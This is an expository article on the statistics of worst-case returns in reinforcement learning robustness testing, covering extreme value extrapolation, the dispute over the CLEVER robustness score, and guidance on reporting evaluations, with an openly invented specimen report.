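Quantile guarantees do not limit how far returns can fall below the sampled minimum. Researchers can try to estimate this distance with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics developed for events such as floods and record winds, by extrapolating from the spread of the lowest sampled returns. *On Distributionally Robust Extreme Value Analysis* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) describes a typical task, which is to use 200 years of wind records to estimate the wind speed that New York exceeds once in 1,000 years.

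### Why sample minima follow a common pattern

Suppose the evaluator draws N environments independently and measures their returns exactly. V(g) is again the probability that a random environment has a return within g of the robust return. For small g, it is often close to C g^α, where C is a constant. With d uncertain parameters, α is d/2 for a smooth minimum inside the set and d for a corner with a linear slope. The probability that the coverage gap exceeds g is then

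(1 − C g^α)^N ≈ exp(−N C g^α),

which is a Weibull distribution. Policies with the same α differ only in the scale of the gap.

A theorem by Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko covers other cases too. If the largest of N independent draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches any limiting distribution that isn't a single point, that distribution has the form

exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)),

up to a further shift and rescaling. For minima, we apply it to the returns with their signs reversed. The shape parameter ξ describes the tail. If ξ is positive, returns can fall without limit, and very low ones are relatively common. If ξ is negative, there is a lowest possible return, called the endpoint. The case ξ = 0, named after Gumbel, includes the normal and exponential distributions.

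The Weibull case above has ξ = −1/α. Its endpoint is the robust return, so in principle an evaluator can estimate J_rob from the sampled returns. Bounded returns rule out a positive ξ, but they don't guarantee a negative one. Fraga Alves and Neves (2013) study distributions that have a finite endpoint and ξ = 0. With many parameters, a negative ξ is also hard to distinguish from zero. At a corner with 20 parameters, for example, ξ is −0.05.

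### An interval from the two lowest returns

In 1981, Laurens de Haan showed how to turn this theory into a confidence interval for the minimum of a function. de Carvalho (2011), in *Confidence intervals for the minimum of a function using extreme value statistics*, gives the formula. If J₍₁₎ and J₍₂₎ are the lowest and second-lowest returns, the interval runs from

J₍₁₎ − (J₍₂₎ − J₍₁₎) / ((1 − δ)^(−1/α) − 1)

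up to J₍₁₎. It contains J_rob with a probability that approaches 1 − δ as N grows.

The proof uses the ratio of the unknown distance J₍₁₎ − J_rob to the known distance J₍₂₎ − J₍₁₎. As the sample grows, the probability that this ratio is at most x approaches (x/(1 + x))^α, which depends on neither C nor N. Setting this probability to 1 − δ and solving for x gives the formula. The method requires independent random environments, exact returns, a known α, and a sample large enough for V(g) to follow its power law at the distances involved. De Haan also assumed uniform sampling and a single worst point, though *Estimation of the extreme value and the extreme points* extends the method to other sampling distributions.

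Suppose the two lowest returns are 2,100 and 2,110. The table shows the lower end of the 95% interval for different kinds of worst case.

| Worst case | α | Multiple of the 10-point distance | Lower end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two parameters, smooth minimum inside | 1 | 19 | 1,910 |
| Two parameters, corner | 2 | 38 | 1,715 |
| Six parameters, smooth minimum inside | 3 | 58 | 1,520 |
| Twenty parameters, corner | 20 | 389 | −1,794 |

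De Haan generally recommends α = d/2. If the worst case is actually at a corner, a nominal 95% interval then covers it with probability 0.95², or about 90%, so choosing the wrong α does limited harm. The interval's width is a bigger problem. For the earlier policy with 20 parameters and a robust return of 1,000, the two lowest of 1,000 sampled returns are about 35 points apart on average. With the correct α of 20, the interval extends about 13,600 points below the sampled minimum of roughly 1,600.

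Even with two parameters, the sample may be too small. De Carvalho tested the method on six standard functions, including the Easom function, which is almost flat over a wide square except for a narrow pit that reaches −1. With 10,000 points per sample, the 95% intervals ran from −4.55 to −0.33 on average over 1,000 trials. That average interval contains −1, but about a quarter of such samples contain no value below −0.05. Their intervals can't reach −1, because each extends below the lowest value by only 19 times the distance between the two lowest values.

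### Fitting more of the tail

Analysts usually fit a curve to more than two extreme values. They choose a threshold u and look at how far the returns below it fall short. If u is low enough, the probability that such a return falls short by more than y is approximately

(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale. This is the generalized Pareto distribution. For a negative ξ, the estimated endpoint is u − β/|ξ|.

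The estimated endpoint is very sensitive to ξ. With u = 2,400 and β = 150, it is 2,100 if ξ is −0.5, 1,800 if ξ is −0.25 and 900 if ξ is −0.1. *Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, 2026) suggests using about √N extreme values as a rule of thumb, which is 32 for 1,000 environments. If the true ξ is −0.25, the standard error of a maximum-likelihood estimate from 32 values is about 0.13. A 95% interval for ξ would run from about −0.5 to 0, which corresponds to anything from an endpoint of about 2,100 to no lower limit.

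With few extreme returns, maximum likelihood may not give an estimate of the lowest possible return. Hall and Wang (1999), in *Estimating the end-point of a probability distribution using minimum-distance methods*, proposed a minimum-distance method that is well defined much more often in such cases.

The fit also depends on the threshold, since one too close to the bulk of the returns makes the fit describe ordinary environments, and one too extreme leaves too few returns to fit. Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, point out that there is no general result for where to put it. Instead of choosing a curve for the tail, they assume only that the probability density is convex beyond the threshold, and compute the worst value of the quantity of interest over all such tails. However, convexity rules out a separate bump in the tail, such as one produced by a small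 cluster of environments where a robot falls.

### How well have extrapolations done?

None of the following three tests tries to find an endpoint. They estimate quantities that a larger sample can check.

*Toward Scalable Risk Analysis for Stochastic Systems Using Extreme Value Theory* (Arsenault, Wang and Chapman, 2022) used between 20 and 99 samples to estimate how far costs exceed their mean in the worst 1% of cases. It tested six known distributions, with 10,000 runs for each sample size. Tail fitting had a lower average error than the ordinary estimate in the smaller samples, but a higher one once there were enough data.

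That advantage is partly due to a weak baseline. The ordinary estimate gives each sample a weight of 1/m, where m is the sample size, so with 20 samples even the largest cost represents 5% of cases instead of 1%. In an application to sewer overflows, Arsenault and colleagues had 20 monthly totals and fitted the tail to only the two highest, which are hardly enough to distinguish one tail shape from another.

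Baez, Frias and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*, forecast what a longer search would find. Their software looks for pairs of secret inputs that make a program do very different amounts of work, since an attacker could learn about the secret from the difference. In one example, the largest difference in the first 3,226 trials was 69 instructions. They fitted an exponential tail to the 13 differences above 32 and compared its forecasts with what the search found next.

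| Further trials | Forecast maximum | 95% interval | Observed maximum |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 43.3 | 36.3–50.3 | 84 |
| 5,000 | 59.4 | 42.4–76.4 | 96 |
| 20,000 | 73.3 | 47.7–98.9 | 96 |

All three forecasts are too low, and the shorter two have intervals that miss the observed maximum. The first is below the 69 already seen. Baez and colleagues say their extrapolations overestimate the worst case by 33% to 207% and do not underestimate it, which is hard to reconcile with this example. Across their comparisons, extrapolation beat the simpler statistical methods in 14% of cases and tied in 64%. Their search also uses earlier results to choose new inputs, so the trials aren't the independent draws that the theory requires. The same objection applies to fitting a tail to returns from an adversarial search.

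Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) come closer to sampling environments at random in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They drew prompts at random and calculated the probability that each would make a language model produce a specific harmful output. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new prompts. To do this, they transformed the probabilities into scores whose tail should be of the Gumbel type, then fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts above each.

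The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual maximum 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a log-normal distribution fitted to all the prompts were too low 72% of the time. In a related test, Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose which of two models would generate the most effective prompt for a fixed budget. They chose correctly 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the true results differed by more than a factor of 100. An evaluator should therefore be wary of ranking policies by small differences in extrapolated returns.

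For the 20-parameter policy, the same kind of line fit to returns from 1,000 environments typically forecasts a lowest return of about 1,390 across 100,000 environments. The actual lowest return is typically about 1,460. The forecast is closer to it than the sampled minimum of about 1,600 is, but both are far above the robust return of 1,000.

### Failures that leave no trace in the tail

*Why does Monte Carlo Fail to Work Properly in High-Dimensional Optimization Problems?* (Polyak and Shcherbakov, 2016) constructs a function that slopes gently down to −0.5 on one side of a ball and drops to −1 in a thin cap on the other. With 15 parameters, a random point lands in the cap with probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. The lowest sampled values therefore all come from the gentle slope, and estimates based on them approach −0.5 instead of −1.

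The same error can occur when a policy falls over only in a narrow band of friction values. If its returns elsewhere range smoothly from 2,500 to 3,500 and no sampled environment lies in the band, the fitted endpoint will be near 2,500. The fit may look excellent because it correctly describes the environments outside the band. Neither more episodes nor a better estimate of ξ will help.

Statistical error bars on an extrapolation assume that the tail model is correct. Blanchet and Murthy quote a warning that the uncertainty should therefore be treated as a lower bound. They propose calculating the worst quantile over all distributions within a chosen distance of the fitted one. The result is more cautious, but someone has to choose the distance, and nobody can tell from the sample whether it is large enough to allow for an unseen failure.

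Measurement noise causes the opposite error. The earlier policy earns 2,000 in every environment, but if its returns are measured with a standard error of 91 points, the two lowest of 1,000 averages are about 1,704 and 1,730. With two uncertain parameters and α = 1, de Haan's 95% interval then runs on average from about 1,210 to 1,704, entirely below the correct value of 2,000. Normally distributed noise also has no lower limit, so the measured averages have none either, even when the true returns do. *Local optimization-based statistical inference* (2015) discusses locating a function's minimum from noisy measurements, and its author knew of no existing confidence interval for that problem.

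### The dispute over CLEVER

CLEVER, a robustness score for image classifiers, uses an extrapolated extreme in place of a proven one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced it to estimate how much an image can change before the classifier might give a different answer. If the classifier's answer outscores another by a margin m, and this margin changes by at most L per unit of change in the image, then no change smaller than m/L can make the other answer score higher. L is a Lipschitz constant, like the one in the lower bound from a grid.

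Because L is hard to calculate, CLEVER estimates it. It measures the slope of the margin at random points near the image and keeps the steepest slope from each batch. It then fits an extreme value distribution with a finite endpoint to those values and uses the endpoint as L. In the original tests, the scores agreed with the sizes of the changes that strong attacks needed.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample is a classifier that first rounds the image's values. Its output is a staircase, flat almost everywhere with sudden jumps, so the slope at random points is zero and CLEVER rates the classifier as highly robust. The theory doesn't cover a staircase, because it has no finite L. But replacing each jump with a very steep ramp makes L finite, and random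 points still almost always miss the ramps, so the score is still wrong and the user gets no warning.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score is meant for designers who know how their network works and can calculate slopes as if the rounding step left its input unchanged. In the paper's test of a large classifier on 100 images, the average score for the most easily confused alternative label was 0.142 without rounding and 0.102 with it, so rounding no longer made the classifier look more robust. An attack on the unmodified classifier needed an average change of 0.206.

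The reply solves the problem of a known rounding step, but it doesn't make the score a bound, because the sample can still miss a steep region that the designer doesn't know about. A score below the size of a successful attack doesn't prove that the score is a bound either, since a better attack might succeed with a change smaller than the score.

*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared CLEVER's estimates of L with those of a method with guaranteed results. CLEVER's were about 1% too low on average, which makes a network look slightly too robust. But at one point in a training run, CLEVER estimated L at about 127, while its other estimates in that run were below 4. Only the guaranteed method showed that the outlier was wrong. For a simulated robot, a fall between two nearby friction values is like one of Goodfellow's ramps, so slopes measured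 at random frictions can't supply a safe L for a grid bound.

### Using and checking an extrapolated return

Extrapolating the lowest return to a larger test can help an evaluator decide whether that test is worthwhile. If the forecast for ten times as many environments is only slightly below the current minimum, more random sampling will probably add little, unless there is a separate failure region. A much lower forecast is a reason to search near the worst environments found so far. The forecast is not a lower bound on the robust return in either case.

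The evaluator can check the method on held-out environments, as Jones and colleagues did by dividing their prompts into separate sets for forecasting and testing. With 10,000 random environments, the evaluator could form ten groups of 1,000, fit the tail to the returns from 100 environments in each group, and forecast the lowest return among the other 900. Each group gives an independent comparison between the forecast and the actual minimum. Repeatedly reshuffling all 10,000 would be less informative, because the same few low returns would determine most of the comparisons. The evaluator should fix the threshold rule and the number of episodes per environment beforehand, and report how often the actual minimum was below the forecast.

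A larger held-out set can also expose failures that the fit missed. The earlier policy that fails in 0.05% of environments will often pass 1,000 tests, but it will fail at least once in 9,000 further environments 99% of the time. The lowest return among all 10,000 is then a better guide than any forecast from the first 1,000. Extrapolation is useful only for predicting returns beyond those 10,000 environments, where the evaluator has no held-out returns to check the predictions.

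## How should robustness be reported?

The lowest return found in testing is an upper bound on the worst-case return, a random sample of environments can bound how common bad environments are, and only a proof can give a lower bound on the worst-case return. None of these can replace the others, so a useful robustness report includes several, with enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests.

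### Describing the test

A robustness report should first state the uncertainty set, including which parameters vary, over what ranges, under what constraints, and whether they stay fixed during an episode. In RobustRLlib, Chen and colleagues describe each disturbance by where it acts, what it changes, its type, its size, a resampling rule, an optional schedule and a random seed. The resampling rule distinguishes static from time-varying uncertainty. For example, one of their tests sets Hopper's motors to 80% strength for the whole episode, and another weakens them gradually to 80% over 1,000 steps.

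A list of what varies across the test environments also lets readers see what was left out. When Chen and colleagues delayed the actions in Hopper, the score dropped by about two-thirds, because a balancing robot falls if its corrections come late. A robust return computed over friction and mass doesn't account for such delays.

Evaluators should then state how they chose the test environments, how many they used and how many episodes they ran in each. The choice of grid or distribution determines which failures the test is likely to find, and the sampled minimum depends on both counts. Mohan and colleagues point out that studies of attacks on policies differ so much in their attack settings, budgets and metrics that their robustness claims are hard to compare.

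### Reporting what a search found

Researchers should report the parameter values of the worst environment they found, the policy's return there on fresh episodes, an upper confidence limit on that return, and the search method and budget. Others can then use the parameter values to reproduce the failure, test their own policies in that environment, and judge whether it is realistic.

A curve of the lowest return against the search budget shows whether the search was still finding worse environments when it stopped. Evaluators should measure each point on the curve with fresh episodes. Otherwise noise will make the curve fall even for a policy that earns the same return everywhere.

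A flat curve may only mean that the search was weak. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that when attacks on classifiers got a larger budget, random search leveled off while better searches kept finding new errors. It is therefore worth plotting at least two kinds of search. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) goes further by selecting combinations of attacks that come close to the strongest available result for a given number of queries.

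A simple check can reveal that a search has missed the worst case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing defenses against attacks, recommends verifying that attacks succeed more often when they are allowed to make larger changes. For transition models, the evaluator can search a small uncertainty set and then a larger one that contains it. The true worst-case return cannot be higher in the larger set, so if the lowest return found there is clearly higher, the second search missed a worse model.

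### Reporting the rest of the set

Returns as low as the worst one found could occur in a tenth of the environment set or in a millionth of it. A quantile guarantee or a CVaR estimate with an interval helps distinguish these cases if the evaluator also states the distribution from which the environments were sampled.

The width of a confidence interval can depend heavily on how it is calculated. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, ran 10,000 episodes at each of nine settings of noise on a robot's observations and actions. At one setting, a navigation policy failed in 3.0% of episodes, with an upper confidence limit of 3.4%. Its mean return was 21.6, but the lower limit on that mean was −278. They calculated this limit with Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for any distribution of returns within a known range, and the 300-point margin implies that they assumed a range of 20,000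 points. With this method, reducing the margin to 10 points would take nine million episodes. An interval based on the measured standard deviation would be much narrower, but it relies on the sample mean being approximately normally distributed.

If someone has proved a lower bound, the report should give it with its assumptions. If nobody has, the entry should read "none", so that readers don't mistake the sampled minimum for a proven bound.

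Nominal and average returns show how much performance a policy gives up to improve its worst case. A report should also list failures separately, because a high score can hide them. In a drawer-opening test by Chen and colleagues, two policies both scored 99.6%, but one kept the strain on the robot's joints within its limit in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

Finally, a map of return over the parameters shows where the policy works. Wu and colleagues publish such heatmaps, and GS and colleagues mark the noise settings at which they are confident that a policy fails in at most 5% of episodes. Their navigation policy meets this standard with 10% noise on its actions alone but fails in 68% of episodes when its observations have the same noise too. Their confidence limits cover the nine settings they tested, not the noise levels in between. With more than two parameters, the evaluator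 can map two at a time and hold the others at their values in the worst case found.

### A specimen report

This report is illustrative. The walking policy and all of its results are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty set | Friction 0.1 to 4.0 and torso mass 0.1 to 5.0, in any combination, both fixed for the whole episode (static) |
| Test environments | A 10 × 10 grid that includes all limits, 30 episodes each; 600 uniform random draws, 10 episodes each; none used for training or tuning |
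| Lowest grid average | 1,940 at friction 0.10 and mass 5.00; 2,030 on 500 fresh episodes |
| Search | CMA-ES, three restarts of 200 environments, 10 episodes each |
| Found worst case | 1,120 on 1,000 fresh episodes at friction 0.31 and mass 4.72; 95% upper limit 1,167; the robot fell in 60% of episodes |
| Quantile guarantee | With 95% confidence, at most 1% of uniform draws have an expected return below 1,420 |
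| CVaR over the worst 5% | 2,290 (95% interval 2,190 to 2,390), from 50 fresh episodes in each of the 30 lowest random environments |
| Proven lower bound | None |
| Nominal return | 3,350 (95% interval 3,300 to 3,400), from 400 episodes |
| Mean over random environments | 3,010 (95% interval 2,980 to 3,040) |
| Total cost | 20,000 episodes, including 1,600 to re-measure points on the search curve |

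The search curve gives the return, on fresh episodes, of the worst environment found so far:

| Environments tried | Random sampling | CMA-ES |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 2,330 | 2,160 |
| 100 | 2,150 | 1,730 |
| 200 | 1,880 | 1,290 |
| 400 | 1,880 | 1,130 |
| 600 | 1,610 | 1,120 |

The map gives average returns at 16 of the 100 grid points:

| Friction | Mass 0.10 | Mass 1.73 | Mass 3.37 | Mass 5.00 |
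|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 2,370 | 2,610 | 2,450 | 1,940 |
| 0.53 | 2,880 | 3,260 | 3,240 | 2,440 |
| 2.27 | 3,020 | 3,380 | 3,310 | 2,890 |
| 4.00 | 2,710 | 3,090 | 3,040 | 2,560 |

A paper that followed the usual grid protocol would report only "worst-case return 1,940". That number is a correct average for one environment but a poor estimate of the robust return. Noise made the corner environment look 90 points worse than it is, and the search found an environment 910 points worse than that corner. The failure lies between grid values, so repeating the grid with more episodes would miss it again.

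The full report is also more useful to an engineer than the single line, because it shows that the policy falls when the floor is slippery and the torso is heavy, and that returns this low are rare under uniform sampling. With that information, the engineer could restrict the load on slippery floors or train the policy further under those conditions.

### What an evaluator may claim

The wording of a claim should match the evidence for it. The first three examples use figures from the specimen.

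| Evidence | Permitted wording | Wording that claims too much |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average on a grid | "The lowest average return in the 100 tested environments was 1,940." | "The worst-case return is 1,940." |
| Fresh episodes in the found worst case | "The robust return is at most 1,167, with 95% confidence." | "The robust return is 1,167." |
| Random sample | "With 95% confidence, at most 1% of environments drawn uniformly from the set have an expected return below 1,420." | "The policy earns at least 1,420 in 99% of real environments." |
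| Proven bound | "The robust return over this set is at least X, assuming Y." | "The policy is safe." |
| Tail extrapolation | "We forecast a lowest return of X among 10,000 random environments." | "The return cannot fall below X." |
| Equal searches against two policies | "Equal searches found a lower return for B than for A." | "A is more robust than B." |

The 1% claim assumes that a measured average is at least as likely to be below the true return as above it. Where rare falls make this doubtful, the evaluator should claim only that at most 0.5% of new draws would produce a ten-episode average below 1,420, the lowest of the 600 measured averages.

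### Comparing policies fairly

Researchers should search for low-return environments separately for each policy, using the same methods and budget, and then test every policy in all the environments found.

Even if the evaluator searches equally hard for each policy's worst environment, the lowest returns found are only upper limits on the robust returns, so they can't establish which policy is more robust. Suppose the searches found 1,700 for A and 1,120 for B. A could still earn nothing in an environment that the search missed. To prove that A has the higher robust return, the evaluator needs a lower bound for A that is above 1,120.

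The final test environments must not be used for training or tuning. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) recommends separate validation and test scenarios, and lists tuning on the final scenarios as a common error. The evaluator can freeze the policies before drawing the random test environments. If a training method used a grid, the test grid should have the same limits but different interior points.

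An evaluator comparing two policies should test both in the same random environments, from the same starting states, and analyze the difference in their returns in each environment. Suppose each policy's returns have a standard deviation of 500 across environments and a correlation of 0.8 with the other's. The difference then has a standard deviation of 316, compared with 707 if each policy were tested on a separate sample. The evaluator therefore needs only a fifth as many environments to compare average returns with the same precision.

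Researchers should also tune all the methods equally. In experiments with *CRAX* (2026), a fast simulator for safe reinforcement learning, changing one training setting raised three methods' rewards on a pushing task from 25–34 to about 81, and all three overtook a fourth method.

Copying results from older papers is risky when the protocols differ. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) describe how CURL, an Atari-playing method, looked better than another called DER because CURL's published score came from a protocol that involved taking a maximum. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER the same way, it scored far above CURL. Comparing minima across protocols is risky for the same reason, because a minimum also depends on how many results it is taken over.

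### What general recommendations leave out

Most of the good advice on reporting reinforcement learning results concerns variation between training runs or episodes. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposes measuring CVaR across training runs and across episodes of a fixed policy. It also advises researchers to report the environment's parameters and hold them constant between experiments, which makes comparisons of algorithms cleaner but removes the variation that a robustness test depends on. To combine results from several environments, the paper converts them to ranks before averaging, so losing by 10 points counts the same as losing by 2,000.

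Agarwal and colleagues recommended confidence intervals from a bootstrap that resamples training runs within each task. If test environments take the place of tasks, these intervals reflect variation between training runs, not uncertainty about returns in untested environments. They also recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest quarter of scores, so a policy that earns 3,000 in 80% of environments and 0 in the rest would have an interquartile mean of 3,000.

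Their performance profiles are easier to adapt. A profile plots the share of scores above each threshold, so a profile over random environments would show every quantile. They also proposed measuring the average shortfall below a target score, which would suit a robot with a minimum acceptable return.

A claim about a training method, rather than a single policy, also requires several training runs, each with its own worst-case search. Five to 20 runs are now standard, according to *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026). In the CRAX experiments, the 95% confidence interval shrank from about 90% of the mean with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, however, three runs gave a narrower interval than 20 because the first few happened to give similar results.

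The usual summary of those runs, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, can also hide failures. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies 100 times on each of 59 tasks. On one pendulum task, about 30% of the runs failed, but all of those failures fell outside that range. They recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. With only ten runs, it is simpler to list the worst case found in each.

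### Cost, rankings and averages

The example takes 20,000 episodes, or up to 20 million simulator steps, which is four times the training budget in the M2TD3 experiments. That is a lot of computation, although the M2TD3 grid for three parameters already uses 30,000 episodes per policy.

A smaller report can use no more than the 3,000 episodes of the two-parameter grid. The evaluator could run five episodes in each of 300 random environments, use 500 to search for worse environments, and use the last 1,000 to re-measure the worst one found. The re-measurement gives a valid upper limit on the robust return. The random environments support the claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of new draws would give a five-episode average below the lowest one observed. The plain grid minimum supports neither statement. If the policy must meet a required return, the evaluator can also stop as soon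 as fresh episodes show that it falls short in one environment.

Benchmark organizers may still want one number for a leaderboard. The lowest return found by search is a reasonable choice if they run the same searches against every entry. Entrants shouldn't run their own, because a weak search would improve their score. The leaderboard should also link to each full report. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) proposes a similar record for medical studies, an "evidence card" that lists what a study established, under which assumptions, and what remains unknown. The proposal explicitly avoids creating a new score. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) argues against simplistic rankings and for publishing full return distributions.

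Average performance is enough if the robot will meet many different environments and good results in some make up for bad results in others. It is a poor guide if one failure is very expensive, or if the robot will only ever work in one environment. In tests by GS and colleagues, a navigation policy with a mean return of 27.0 failed in 12% of episodes, while one with a mean of 21.6 failed in only 3%.

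In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) illustrate the problem using the example of a robot that cooks an excellent breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs otherwise. They propose subtracting a user-chosen multiple of the spread from the average, but they prefer to measure spread by the median distance from the median. If all the good breakfasts were equally good, this distance would be zero, and the score would not penalize the burnt eggs at all, whereas a failure rate or CVaR would.

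The opposite complaint is that a worst case over a very large set is too pessimistic to be useful, and Kurtz and van Parys (2026) agree in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* that such guarantees can become vacuous. For decisions based on uncertain predictions, they compare each decision's worst case with the best achievable worst case, at every size of uncertainty set. An evaluator could similarly report the lowest return found for a policy in each of several nested sets, next to the lowest found for the best policy known for that set. If every known policy has a worst-case return of zero in the largest set, that set's results can't help anyone choose between them.

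### When the plain minimum is enough

The plain minimum is adequate when the test environments make up the whole uncertainty set and the average return in each is precise. For example, if a factory owns twelve robot arms and runs 1,000 episodes on each, and the returns on each arm have a standard deviation of 500, the selection bias is at most about 26 points. The plain minimum is also adequate when the evaluator can prove which environment is worst and tests it.

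Developers can also use the lowest return to check a software update, by running the old and new policies in the same environments with the same random seeds. A drop from 1,940 to 1,200 is a good reason to investigate, whatever the robust return is. An unchanged minimum is weaker evidence, because the update may have created a failure between the tested environments.
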